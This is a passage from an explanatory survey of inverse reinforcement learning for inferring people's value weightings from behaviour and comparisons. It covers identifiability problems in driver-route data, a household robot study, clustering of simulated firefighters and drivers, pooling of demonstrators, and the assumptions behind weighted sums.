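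On average over 1,000 trips, saving time and saving fuel conflict little. The driver who cares only about time uses just 2.4% more fuel than the driver who cares only about fuel, and the fuel driver's trips take just 1.0% longer than the time driver's. Both goals conflict much more with comfort. Compared with the driver who cares only about comfort, the time driver experiences 32% more discomfort and the fuel driver 41% more. This probably explains why no comfort weight is off by more than 0.08, while the errors reach 0.15 for sustainability and 0.22 for efficiency.

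The driver with weights (0, 0.33, 0.67) and the driver with equal weights on all three values are almost impossible to tell apart by their totals. Their average fuel and discomfort each differ by 0.002, and their average times are the same to three decimal places. Drawing another 1,000 trips for the same driver typically changes her average fuel by about 0.08.

### Every set of routes fits a region of weights

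The problem would exist even without correlation, though correlation makes it worse. A driver has a finite number of sensible routes, while her weights can vary continuously, so each set of best routes must be optimal for a whole region of weight vectors. In the earlier table of five routes, the ring road was best for every efficiency weight w between 0.60 and 0.83. With three values, the possible weight vectors form a triangle, and the different policies divide it into polygons within which the driver's behavior stays the same.

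The boundaries between polygons are the weights at which two routes tie. Two routes can tie only if each is better on some value, because a route that is better on everything wins under any weights. When the values tend to rank routes the same way, there are fewer boundaries and the polygons are larger. In Shanghai, longer routes tend to do worse on all three values, so a much shorter route will often win on all of them, and we learn nothing about the weights when a driver chooses it.

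The fitting procedure cannot find the true weights within a region. It adjusts the weights only while the learned policy and the driver use some road at different rates, so it stops at whatever point in the region it reaches first. Averaging ten runs doesn't solve this, because the average is also in the region but may not be close to the true weights.

Drivers who sometimes took the second-best route would be more informative. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data. If the demonstrator always acts optimally, an observer can't detect a change to the reward that keeps the same actions optimal. If the probability that she chooses an action instead rises exponentially with its value, and the observer knows how consistent she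 is, far fewer changes go undetected. These are mainly changes that add a bonus for entering a state and subtract it on leaving, so they cancel over a trip.

When the value rewards are known, such changes matter only if some combination of the values has the same total on every route. If one value were kilometres of progress toward the destination, every route between the same two places would have the same total, so any weight on that value would fit the drivers' routes equally well. (The Pac-Man weights that put a ghost above a win have a similar explanation, because every game ends in exactly one win or one loss.) Fuel and time in Shanghai are not tied together this strictly. With enough trips by drivers who chose probabilistically, their weights could be told apart, but differences of 1% or 2% would require a very large number of trips.

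### Units

So far it has been unclear which weights fit, but even the correct weights depend on the units of the scores. For example, doubling the sustainability scores changed the first driver's weights from (2, 1) to (2, 0.5).

On the road network, the units depend on the map, because Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues put the three costs on similar scales by dividing each one by the cost of the most expensive path. Suppose the city added a road that doubled the highest possible fuel cost. Every sustainability score would then be half as large, and a driver with equal weights would need weights of (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) to make the same choices as before. Her weight on sustainability would rise from a third to a half, even if she never used the new road.

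### How consistent is the driver?

The estimate for a driver who takes the highway on 60% of her trips, and the city route on the rest, also depends on how consistent the observer assumes she is. We can make that assumption explicit with a sharpness β that multiplies the difference between the routes, so that a larger β means more reliable choices. Since the logarithm of the odds of 60 to 40 is 0.405, her efficiency weight is then

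w = (0.8 - 0.405/β) / 1.1

If β is 1, w is 0.36 and she cares more about fuel than time. If β is 2, w is 0.54 and she cares more about time. w is zero when β is about 0.51, and as β increases, w approaches 0.73, where the two routes tie. A frequency of 60% is therefore compatible with any w from 0 up to 0.73, and the observer's assumption about β determines which value they infer.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats temperature, the inverse of sharpness, as part of the behavior model. It defines which rewards are indistinguishable relative to a particular model.

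A third route lets the observer estimate β and w together. If the ring road is also open, a driver with β = 1 and w = 0.36 takes it 133 times for every 100 trips through the city, and one with β = 2 and w = 0.54 takes it 142 times. Both still take the highway 150 times. The observer can now distinguish the two drivers in principle, but would need several thousand trips to do so reliably.

### Mistakes and restrictions

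The exponential model allows for random lapses, but people also make the same mistake repeatedly. Imagine a driver whose efficiency weight w is 0.9. She would take the city route if she knew it takes 1.8 units of time, but she believes it takes 2.2. That would make it slower than the highway as well as dirtier, so she takes the highway every day. An observer who assumes she knows the true travel times concludes that her w is at most 0.73.

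A restriction can have the same effect. If the city bans her car from the centre, she also takes the highway every day. The exponential model with β = 1 predicts at most 69% highway trips, at w = 0, so w = 0 is the closest fit. That weight would mean she doesn't care about time at all, even if she cares mostly about it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, separate a person's reward from her planner, the process that turns the reward into behavior and contains all her biases. They prove that any reward is compatible with any behavior, given a suitable planner, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behavior. A driver who takes the highway purely out of habit has such a planner, so her w could be anything from 0 to 1.

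Preferring simpler explanations would probably not lead an observer to a realistic account of human bias. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward. By this measure, pure habit is among the simplest explanations of any behavior, and minimizing the opposite reward is about as simple an explanation as maximizing the real one. A realistic account is probably more complicated than these. A full model of the planner would have to reproduce details like those in one experiment they cite, where irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

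They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as approximately rational, which behavior alone cannot supply. They don't think this makes the problem hopeless, because people judge one another's aims and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues make several assumptions, including that nobody has negative weights, which rules out the driver with the opposite reward, and that people choose primarily by their values, which rules out the driver who acts from habit. Both are reasonable starting points, and an observer can check some of the others. For example, one who suspects that the driver is wrong about city traffic can ask her how long she thinks the trip takes.

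### Reporting every weight that fits

One way to handle the ambiguity is to report all the weights that fit instead of choosing one vector. For the driver who always takes the highway, that would mean reporting an efficiency weight of at most 0.73. For the Shanghai driver with weights (0, 0.33, 0.67), the range for sustainability would have to include both 0 and 0.148, since both fit her routes. A reader would then know that she might not care about fuel at all.

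If the observer assumes perfect choices, however, a small mistake can make the range much too narrow. Suppose two drivers share the same weights and can use all five routes from the earlier table. One takes the ring road, which requires a w of at least 0.60, and the other takes the highway, which requires a w of at most 0.60. Only a w of exactly 0.60 fits both choices. If either driver made a mistake, the observer will still infer 0.60, even though the true w is different.

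*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) allows for such mistakes without assuming they follow a particular pattern. For each demonstrator, the observer sets a limit ε on how far her behavior may fall short of the best possible. The observer then keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within her limit. Adding a demonstrator either shrinks this set or leaves it unchanged.

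With ε = 0.05 for each of the two drivers, the ring road is compatible with any w between 0.50 and 0.92, and the highway with any w up to 0.70. Together, they narrow w to between 0.50 and 0.70. This range is less precise than a single estimate of 0.60, but much less likely to be wrong.

Kim and colleagues tested their method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that each move a traveler to another square. In one experiment, each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The researchers measured how far behavior that was optimal under the true reward fell short of the best possible under the recovered reward, so a perfect result would be zero. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. A maximum-entropy method barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it tends to reward whatever the demonstrators do most often, including their mistakes.

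The result shows that many poor demonstrators can together reveal weights that none of them reveals alone. But it depends on the limits set on how far each person falls short, and a real observer seldom knows how far that is. If the two drivers' true w were 0.80, the highway would be 0.10 worse than the ring road for the second driver, so a limit of 0.05 would exclude the true value. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and gradually tightening them while checking the results.

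When they need a single reward to act on, they pick the one from the set under which the demonstrators most outperform a deliberately poor policy. This rule can mislead in the same way as Ng and Russell's widest-margin rule, which made the highway driver appear to care only about fuel, so the set of fitting weights is more trustworthy than the single reward.

### Other roads and other questions

Another response is to collect evidence that narrows the set. Suppose the driver with w = 2/3 visits another city, where the faster of two routes saves 0.3 units of time but uses 0.4 more units of fuel. She takes it, which shows that her w is above 0.57. Her choice of the highway at home showed that it was below 0.73, so the two choices together place it between 0.57 and 0.73. Armstrong and Mindermann report a result by Amin and Singh (2016) that watching someone act optimally in environments with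 every possible set of dynamics would remove all the ambiguity except for the reward's scale and an added constant, neither of which affects what is optimal.

An observer can learn a lot from a few environments chosen to make the values conflict. In the Shanghai cost table, for example, residential and unclassified roads have the same rates for fuel and discomfort, but unclassified roads are much faster. An observer could therefore offer a driver a choice between a residential road and an unclassified road one and a half times as long. The longer road takes 44% less time and burns 50% more fuel, with only a tiny difference in discomfort. A driver who cares only about fuel will refuse it, while one who cares only about time will accept it until it is about 2.7 times as long as the residential road. The length at which a driver switches shows how she trades fuel against time. This choice is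 easy to arrange in a simulation, but an observer of real drivers might have to wait for roadworks to change their routes.

Comparisons can help in the same way, because they can include routes the driver would never take. When she takes the ring road, the observer learns only that her w is between 0.60 and 0.83. If she also says she prefers the highway to the city route, the upper limit falls to 0.73. If she says the riverside road and the highway are equally good, her w must be exactly 2/3.

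Like inconsistent choices, inconsistent answers can help. Skalse and colleagues show that noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of the options, while under the exponential model the frequency of each answer also reveals how much better one option is than another. This requires unlimited data and people who make errors exactly as the model assumes.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that in some environments even noiseless comparisons never provide enough information to recover the best policies. The paper also considers tasks that can end at different times, as road trips do. In such tasks, adding the same amount to the reward for every step can change which policies are best without changing the answers the paper's model predicts. For example, if a driver disliked every additional road segment equally, comparing stretches with the same number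 of segments could not reveal how much she disliked them.

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity when each can rule out rewards that the other can't. But they find that most sources have similar ambiguities within a single environment, so adding new environments is more promising. Neither approach corrects for the driver's mistakes. If she overestimates traffic in every city she visits, an observer who watches her in more cities will keep inferring the wrong weights.

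### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result when used. A navigation system that had to reproduce the Shanghai drivers' trips on the same roads could use any of the recovered weights, including those off by 0.22.

The recovered weights can lead to the wrong route when a new road opens. Suppose the city opens a bypass that saves one unit of fuel, adds 0.2 units of time and leaves comfort unchanged. For the driver with true weights (0, 0.33, 0.67), the recovered weights imply that the bypass improves her trip by 0.148 - 0.2 × 0.447, or about 0.06, so the system would send her that way, but under her true weights it makes the trip worse by about 0.13.

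The error can be much larger when the observer also has to learn the value rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a reward can depend on the state an action leads to, a reward that fits perfectly in one environment may be almost arbitrary in another where actions have different effects. Knowing the value rewards prevents this extreme case because only the weights remain uncertain.

The ambiguity also matters when people use the weights to describe a driver rather than to choose a route. The driver with true weights (0, 0.67, 0.33) gives efficiency a third of her total weight, while the driver with true weights (0.67, 0.33, 0) gives it none. Their recovered efficiency weights are 0.18 and 0.14, so anyone comparing those two numbers would conclude that both drivers care a little about efficiency, and by about the same amount.

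## Many people, many weightings

The researchers who created the Shanghai drivers fitted each driver's weights separately. An observer of real people may have only a few trips from each person and might want to pool them, as Ziebart and colleagues did when they fitted one set of weights to 25 cab drivers. Pooling helps if people share the same weights and differ only in skill, like the demonstrators in Kim and colleagues' grid. If people weigh the values differently, the pooled weights may not describe any of them.

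### Two drivers in one pool

Suppose two drivers can each take the city centre, the ring road or the highway from the earlier table of routes. One cares only about time (w = 1) and always takes the city route. The other cares only about fuel (w = 0) and always takes the highway. An observer records the same number of trips from each driver but not who made each trip. The trip totals average -1.95 for efficiency and -1.60 for sustainability. The ring road scores -1.90 and -1.50, so it beats this average on both values.

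This misleads a maximum-entropy fit. With both weights at zero, the model predicts that the three roads are taken equally often, which gives totals of about -1.93 and -1.57. The recorded totals are lower on both values, so the fit would lower both weights from zero. If weights can't be negative, both stay at zero, and the trips appear to come from someone who cares about neither time nor fuel. If the observer instead requires the weights to sum to one, the fit gives a w of about 0.8. The best route for that weight is the ring road, which neither driver ever took.

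Keeping the two records apart would reveal the problem, because the city route requires a w of at least 0.83 and the highway a w of at most 0.60, so no single w fits both drivers. But each road takes the same time and burns the same fuel whoever drives it. The methods below all try to use what people share without mixing up their weights.

### Shared rewards and personal weights

Kishikawa and Arai (2021), in *Multi-Objective Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Non-Negative Matrix Factorization*, use non-negative matrix factorization, a standard technique for splitting one table of numbers into two smaller ones. The original table lists the reward each person gets from each situation, with a row per person and a column per situation. The technique looks for two tables, without negative numbers, whose product is close to the original. One holds each person's weight on each value, and the other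 holds each value's reward in each situation. A conference talk, *Reward Matrix Decomposition for Multi-Objective Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also separates the rewards for the objectives from the weights that experts give them.

The observer doesn't need to know the value rewards beforehand, but several factorizations may fit. Suppose two values score three roads (3, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3). A driver with weights (2/3, 1/3) then has combined rewards of (2, 1, 1), and one with weights (1/3, 2/3) has (1, 1, 2). The combined rewards would be the same if the two values were instead (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2) and each driver cared only about a different one. We can't tell from the table whether the drivers balance the same two values differently or have no values in common.

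Data from more people can rule out alternative factorizations if some of those people have extreme weights. A third driver who cares only about the first of the original values has combined rewards of (3, 1, 0). To produce these from (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2), she would need weights of 2 and -1, but the method doesn't allow negative weights, so that pair is ruled out. If a fourth driver cares only about the second value, only the original factorization remains, apart from changes to the order and scale of the values. More factorizations would remain possible if everyone had moderate weights.

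The scales remain a problem, as the units of fuel were for a single driver. The observer can learn that one driver leans more toward a value than another driver does, but not that she cares more about that value than about another value. The factors are also unnamed, so someone has to look at the rewards and judge whether a factor represents, say, sustainability. If the observer builds the table by inferring each person's combined reward from her behavior, all the ambiguity in each reward carries over to the factors.

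In the workshop paper *Learning from Diverse Experts*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) infer a separate vector of rewards for each demonstrator but penalize differences between the vectors. They call the resulting agreement "reward consensus". In the example with two drivers, such a penalty would favor the explanation in which they share both values and differ only in their weights. Assuming shared values is reasonable when the objectives are physical quantities like speed and energy, but riskier when they are ethical values, because people may mean different things by "safety".

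Yang and colleagues' method also uses labels that give the preference behind each trajectory, and a second network predicts any missing labels. They report that the method is competitive when labels are few and noisy, and that it approaches the demonstrators' performance when every trajectory is labeled. The result with full labels is little evidence that the method can recover weights, because the preferences were part of the input. The tests with few labels are closer to the situation of an observer who has only behavior.

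A group can share constraints as well as rewards. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* extracts the constraints that all demonstrators obey, along with each demonstrator's preferences. For example, firefighters in a crew might all follow the same safety rule but weigh professionalism and proximity differently.

### One policy for every weighting

If the value rewards are known, an observer can work in the reverse order, first learning how to act under every weighting and then finding the weighting that best matches a person. Lu, Mannion and Mason call their version dynamic weight-based preference inference in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024, first released in April 2023). Their motivating example is a portfolio manager who wants to put more weight on profit than on risk but can't say whether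 the weight should be 0.7 or 0.8.

They first train an agent on many weight vectors. Before each round of practice, the agent draws one at random from a grid with points as little as 0.01 apart and learns to act well for it. The trained agent then produces demonstrations, some deliberately imperfect, for different weight vectors. They use these to train a neural network that takes a description of a demonstration and outputs the weights that produced it. To infer a new person's weights, the observer runs that person's demonstration through the network once.

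The person supplies no training data and answers no questions. Earlier methods needed much more computation for each person. According to Lu and colleagues, Ikenaga and Arai's method picks weights at random, trains an agent from scratch for each set, and compares the agent's totals with the person's. Barrett and Narayanan's method learns the best behavior for all weights at once and keeps the weights consistent with every action the person took. This is efficient, but a single mistake can rule out the person's true weights.

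Lu and colleagues tested their method on three simulated tasks: Traffic, Item Gathering, and Deep Sea Treasure, a standard submarine game in which the player weighs larger treasures against the time needed to reach them. They report that it was significantly faster and more accurate than two existing methods, and that it stayed accurate when the demonstrations were imperfect. This robustness may not extend to human mistakes, because the imperfections in the network's training data come from an agent that sometimes picks a slightly worse action, not from one with false beliefs, such as a driver who is wrong about city traffic.

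A network that always outputs one weight vector also hides ambiguity. With the five routes from the earlier table, every w between 0.60 and 0.83 produces the same demonstration, a trip on the ring road. The training data would pair that trip with about two dozen weights, and a network trained to minimize squared error would output their average, roughly 0.71. That is a sensible guess, but it depends on which weights the designer chose to train on.

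### Promptable Behaviors: weights from real users

*Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to a household robot and collected data from real people. The robot moves through simulated houses, sees only through its camera, and has to find a given type of object. Its five objectives are to finish quickly, take a short path, explore the house, see many objects, and stay safe by avoiding collisions and places where it could get stuck. One user may want the robot to search at midnight without waking a child, while another may be in a hurry and not mind a few bumps.

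Hwang and colleagues trained a single policy in 10,000 simulated houses for 130 million steps, drawing new weights at random for each attempt. After training, the policy stays fixed and only the weights change from user to user. They compared three ways of finding each user's weights.

For a demonstration, they look for the weights under which the policy would most probably have made the same moves as the user. If π(a|s;w) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s when given weights w, they minimize

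L(w) = -Σ log π(a|s;w)

where the sum runs over the steps of the demonstration. They start the search from several different weight vectors and average the results. With at most five numbers to adjust and no retraining, the search is quick.

They also ask users to compare trajectories in pairs or in groups. Pairwise comparisons use the same Bradley-Terry model as the emergency and delivery robots, except that users can skip a pair they can't tell apart. In a group comparison, the user sees two sets of trajectories, each produced with its own weights, and says which set is better. Showing several examples makes the difference in style easier to see. Each answer rules out part of the space of possible weights.

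The third method is to describe the preference in words and have ChatGPT turn the description into weights.

Users gave demonstrations and comparisons for five scenarios, each prioritizing one or two objectives. The researchers compared the inferred weights with weights that human experts had written for each scenario, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. They also showed participants a scenario with two trajectories, one produced for that scenario and one for another, and asked which suited it better. The win rate is the share of these judgments that favored the trajectory produced for the scenario, so guessing would give 50%.

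| Evidence from the user | Amount | Similarity to the experts' weights | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1 | 0.707 | 55.6% |
| Comparisons of single trajectories | 50 | 0.358 | 55.2% |
| Comparisons of groups of two | 25 | 0.935 | 65.0% |
| Comparisons of groups of five | 10 | 0.862 | 58.8% |
| Description in words | 1 | 0.614 | 60.0% |

Groups of two did best on both measures. All three kinds of comparison in the table required the user to watch 100 trajectories, so using groups reduced the number of answers needed but not the viewing time.

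The similarity scores are less impressive than they look because, with five objectives and no negative weights, equal weights have a similarity of at least 0.447 to the experts' weights, whatever those are. Fifty comparisons of single trajectories therefore produced worse weights than simply weighting all the objectives equally, which requires no comparisons. Reaching 0.897 took 500 comparisons.

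The likely reason is that these weights were too extreme. The researchers report an index of how unequal the weights were. For single comparisons it was always 0.800, the value the standard Gini index gives when one of five objectives has all the weight. Because the weights must sum to one, a user who is more consistent than the model assumes will get extreme weights, like the driver who took the highway 88% of the time.

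Demonstrations had the opposite problem and gave the most even weights. Hwang and colleagues suggest that several weight vectors may produce the same trajectory, as they do for the drivers in Shanghai. Their tests of the robot support this. The robot took an average of 51.9 steps when safety was the priority and 51.8 when speed was. It earned the same speed reward in both cases, and its safety reward was only slightly higher when safety came first. So a user who shows the robot a quick, careful search could have either priority.

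The inference also assumes that a person with given weights would act as the robot does. The robot found the object in only 50% to 68% of its attempts, depending on the weights. A user who is better than the robot at finding mugs may walk straight to the kitchen because she expects one to be there, and so look like someone who puts a lot of weight on short paths.

Win rates are a more direct test, because people judged the resulting behavior. They are all above 50%, but people judged even the best method's trajectory less suitable about a third of the time. The two measures also rank some methods differently. Descriptions in words gave weights less like the experts' than demonstrations did, yet people preferred the resulting trajectories more often. People may care about differences in behavior that don't show up in a comparison of weights, or the experts' weights may not be the best ones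 for this robot.

These results are among the few in this literature based on human data, but they concern a narrow question. The users acted out scenarios, and the experts' weights represent what each scenario seems to call for. The study shows that people can communicate a given priority to a robot with a couple of dozen comparisons. It was not designed to measure how much any participant personally cares about safety or speed, and it assumed that preferences are linear and constant.

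### Sorting people into clusters

Inferring separate weights for everyone in a city would take a lot of data from each person. If many people have similar weights, it may be enough to find a few typical weightings and decide which one fits each person best. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does this while also learning the value rewards and a policy for each group.

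They again assume that people share a grounding, though near agreement is enough. They cite medicine as a field with that kind of agreement, and the World Values Survey as evidence that people's weights differ. They expect to find groups of people with similar weights, since culture influences those weights.

They learn from comparisons because, as in the group's other work, they doubt that behavior reliably shows how the worse options rank. For each pair of trajectories, a person says which is better on each value and which she prefers overall, or that the two are equal. She doesn't have to give the precise grades that the group's method for a single person requires.

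The researchers judge a set of clusters by three measures, each of which depends on how often two rankings order a pair of trajectories differently:

- Coherence is the share of pairs on which the learned value rewards agree with people's answers about a single value.
- Representativeness is the share of pairs on which a cluster's weights agree with its members' overall preferences, averaged over people.
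- Conciseness is the share of pairs on which the two most similar clusters disagree. If it is near zero, two of the clusters are almost duplicates.

They first require the value rewards to be as coherent as possible. Then they look for clusters and weights that minimize

(1 - representativeness) / (1 + conciseness)

Giving every person their own cluster would make the numerator small, but the clusters might be nearly identical. The denominator discourages this only mildly, since it always stays between 1 and 2. The researchers chose the formula to put representing people well first.

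The algorithm starts with a fixed set of comparisons and alternates between two steps. It assigns each person to the cluster whose weights best predict her answers, then adjusts the value rewards and the clusters' weights to predict the answers better. Occasional random changes help it escape poor solutions. Once this gives a reasonable first guess, the algorithm begins to train a policy that accepts any of the clusters' weights. At regular intervals it shows pairs of trajectories from the policy's recent attempts to a few randomly chosen people, and uses their answers to revise the rewards, weights and clusters.

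All the people in the tests were simulated. In a version of the burning building test, 15 firefighters shared five weightings of professionalism and proximity, with three firefighters to each. In the second test, 28 drivers shared 14 weightings of achievement (reaching the destination), pedestrian safety, and comfort. One fifth of the trajectories compared at the start came from random behavior, so the comparisons covered bad options as well as good ones.

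Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues compared their algorithm with a version limited to the first set of questions, and with the method of Mu and colleagues, which learns rewards from comparisons made under stated weights. That method does not form clusters, so they gave it as many evenly spaced weightings as there were people and assigned each person to the one that fitted best. The table shows averages over ten runs. The last column gives the largest amount, across all weightings, by which the clusters' policies fell short of the best known policies.

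| Test | Method | Clusters found | Representativeness | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters (5 weightings) | No further questions | 2.0 | 91.5% | 46.7 |
| | Mu and colleagues | 2.7 | 92.2% | 1.2 |
| | Full algorithm | 4.2 | 96.8% | 0.2 |
| Drivers (14 weightings) | No further questions | 2.0 | 77.1% | 18.6 |
| | Mu and colleagues | 7.2 | 89.0% | 1.8 |
| | Full algorithm | 5.0 | 90.8% | 1.5 |

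The first row shows that predicting held-back answers is not a sufficient test of recovered values. Those clusters predicted 91.5% of the answers that the researchers had held back, but the policies trained on them were useless. The best firefighters score between about 4 and 7.5 on each value, so a shortfall of 46.7 means a total far below zero. A policy trained on a learned reward learns whatever behavior scores highly, including behavior that the reward scores highly by mistake, and a fixed set of comparisons may not contain the trajectories where those mistakes occur. Asking about the policy's own attempts reveals them.

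The full algorithm only needs people to say what they prefer and how they understand the values. That is much easier than judging a pair under weights someone else has stated, as Mu and colleagues' method requires.

The main results concern predicted answers and policies, and include no direct comparison between the clusters' weights and the simulated people's own. In one run with the firefighters, the four clusters' weights on professionalism were 0.002, 0.320, 0.548 and 1.000, which covers the range well. But most runs found only four clusters for the firefighters' five weightings, so some firefighters received weights that belonged to others. The method reduced the drivers' 14 weightings to about five. A cluster's weights summarize its members and may not exactly match any one member's.

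Clusters can also be hard to tell apart. In the firefighter test, the two most similar clusters disagreed on only about 5% of pairs. Each firefighter gave 100 overall comparisons at the start, so only about five answers would distinguish these two clusters, and a few careless answers could put a person in the wrong one. This has little effect on a simulated firefighter's behavior, but it could produce a quite different description of what a real person values.

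Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that two clusters sometimes have different weights but lead to the same policy. This is the Shanghai problem at the level of groups, although here the comparisons can still distinguish the clusters. They also found that only 47.1% of the firefighter clusters' weights led to policies exactly on the Pareto front, though most of the others came close. They want to reduce the number of questions before using the method with people. They have tested an earlier version on real-world data, but only for single choices, not sequences of actions.

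### What to pool and what to keep apart

Sorting people into groups limits the damage from pooling, but the estimate for each group then draws only on its own members' preferences. Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, work out how much one demonstrator's data can help reproduce the policy of another who makes different trade-offs. They do not infer rewards or weights, and they assume that every demonstrator's policy is Pareto-optimal.

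The simplest way to copy someone is behavioral cloning, which trains a program to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove that cloning a pool of several demonstrators can fail however much data there is. They construct a problem in which another policy beats the pooled clone on every objective, by at least a third of the largest total any policy could earn. Their informal example is a clone trained on two drivers, one who puts speed first and one who puts safety first. The clone drives fast in some places and cautiously in others, and serves neither aim well.

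The two drivers at the start of this section show the same effect on a small scale. A policy cloned from their pooled trips would alternate between the city and the highway, and on average it would take more time and use more fuel than the ring road. More trips would not help, because neither driver ever takes the ring road. Finding such a compromise requires rewards as well as examples. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) starts from just two sets of demonstrations, such as one that favors speed and one that favors saving energy, and generates policies for the trade-offs between them.

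Cloning each demonstrator separately avoids the failure but wastes data, because each person has to show what she would do in nearly every state, including the many where everyone would do the same thing.

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect such overlap. Two Pareto-optimal policies are neighbors if some weight vector makes them tie for best, with nothing else tied except mixtures of the two. They prove that if two neighbors differ in four states, you can turn one into the other by changing its action in one state at a time, and every policy along the way is also Pareto-optimal. A small shift in trade-offs therefore doesn't require a completely different way of acting. But the theorem applies to neighbors, and people with very different weights may disagree in many more states.

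Their algorithm uses the overlap as follows:

1. Find every state in which two demonstrators have taken different actions.
2. Remove those states from the pooled data. What remains is the common data.
3. For each demonstrator, clone a policy from her own data plus the common data.

On a road network, the drivers would pool their trip records for stretches where they always make the same turns, and keep separate records for the junctions where they turn differently.

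The gain depends on how many states the demonstrators disagree on and how similar their journeys are. The researchers prove that the error for demonstrator ℓ is at most proportional to

C × (common states) / N + (disputed states) / Nₗ

Here N is the total number of recorded steps, and Nₗ is the number from demonstrator ℓ. C is the largest ratio, over the common states, of how often demonstrator ℓ visits a state to how often that state appears in the pooled data. Suppose ten people contribute n steps each on a map with 1,000 states, and they disagree in 20 of them. If they all visit the common states equally often, C is 1 and the bound is 980/(10n) + 20/n, or 118/n. With one person's data alone, the bound would be 1,000/n, more than eight times as large. But if one person often visits places where nobody else goes, C for her can be as high as 10, and then the others' data don't help. The researchers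 also prove that no algorithm of this kind can do better in general, except by a constant factor.

They tested the method on three simulated tasks, including Deep Sea Treasure, each with two demonstrators at opposite extremes. Over 100 trials, cloning the pooled demonstrations never reached the Pareto front. Cloning each demonstrator separately did, but it needed more data than the new algorithm. They also simulated a drone with one demonstrator who flies fast and one who saves energy. Here they pooled actions from nearby states, because no two flights pass through exactly the same one. Generous pooling helped when there was little data but hurt when there was more, because it mixed in actions that one of the demonstrators would not have taken.

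All the demonstrators were programs, and the algorithm can make a mistake that would matter with people. It treats a state as common if no one has disagreed there, even if only one person has ever visited it. If one driver shows a habit on a street nobody else has used, the algorithm makes that habit part of everyone's policy until another driver does something different there.

The states that this algorithm keeps separate are the informative ones for an observer who wants to infer weights. A stretch of road where everyone makes the same turn can improve estimates of how much time and fuel driving there takes, and it may rule out some weights, but the same ones for every driver. Only junctions where two drivers turn differently can show how their weights differ.

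### Describing many people or choosing for them

Even after recovering each person's weights, we still need a way to make decisions that affect them all. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues refer to a scheme by Liscio and colleagues that separates estimating each person's value system from combining those systems into one for the whole society.

Most of the methods in this section estimate people's weights but don't settle whose weights to follow when they conflict. Factorization gives each person a row of weights. Lu and colleagues' network and the household robot handle one person at a time. If two people share the robot and one wants speed while the other wants quiet, the method has no way to choose between them. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues produce a separate policy for each demonstrator. The clusters are a partial exception because everyone in a cluster gets the same weights and policy, but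 the method doesn't choose among the clusters. The delivery robot did follow a single weighting, which Peschl and colleagues obtained by letting one judge decide how much each demonstrator should count.

Combining people's weights requires a rule, and the weights alone don't supply one. Suppose the two drivers, one with w = 1 and the other with w = 0, have to share a car. Averaging their weights gives 0.5, and at that weight the best of the three roads is the highway, which is the fuel-saver's favorite but also the slowest.

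Another rule compares each person's loss with the largest loss she could suffer. On the ring road, the driver who cares about time loses 0.1 out of a possible 0.3, or 33%, and the one who cares about fuel loses 0.3 out of a possible 0.8, or 38%. On the highway, the first loses 100% and the second loses nothing. The ring road is the best choice under this rule because it keeps the larger of the two percentages smallest. Both rules use the same, perfectly accurate weights, but they differ in how they compare one person's loss with another's, and no record of either person's driving shows how to make that comparison.

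Pooling the trips is also a rule for how much each driver counts, though nobody chose it deliberately. A driver who makes three times as many trips as another counts three times as much in the averages the observer fits the weights to.

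## What a weighted sum assumes about trade-offs

Almost every method so far represents a person's preferences by a weighted sum. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strict and limits the value systems their model can represent. A fitting procedure will return weights even for people whose choices no weights could produce, so we need to know what a person's preferences must be like for the weights to be meaningful.

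Suppose a carer looks after an elderly patient in his home. She values his safety and his independence, and we can score each way of organizing his care on both.

### Five assumptions about the carer

If the carer's preferences are a weighted sum with positive weights, enough independence can make up for any loss of safety. With weights of 0.7 on safety and 0.3 on independence, she would give up three points of safety for anything over seven points of independence, and thirty points for anything over seventy. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues want their model to allow this because it explains why a driver who puts speed first may still take the slower highway. But some moral rules do not seem to allow such trade-offs. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, give the example of a robot that has to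 buy something and should never steal it, however much time or money that would save. They argue that observing people is not enough to specify a reward for norms like this.

A weighted sum also assumes that values trade off at a constant rate. Suppose we measure the patient's independence by how many times he goes out each week. The carer might accept a considerable risk so that he can go out once instead of never, but hardly any risk so that he can go out ten times instead of nine. Under a weighted sum, she would accept the same risk for each additional outing.

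A weighted sum also assumes that the worth of one value does not depend on the level of the others. This is doubtful for loyalty and justice. Standing by a friend is admirable if he has been falsely accused, but may be worth nothing, or less than nothing, if it means helping him hide a crime. A weighted sum gives loyalty the same credit in both cases.

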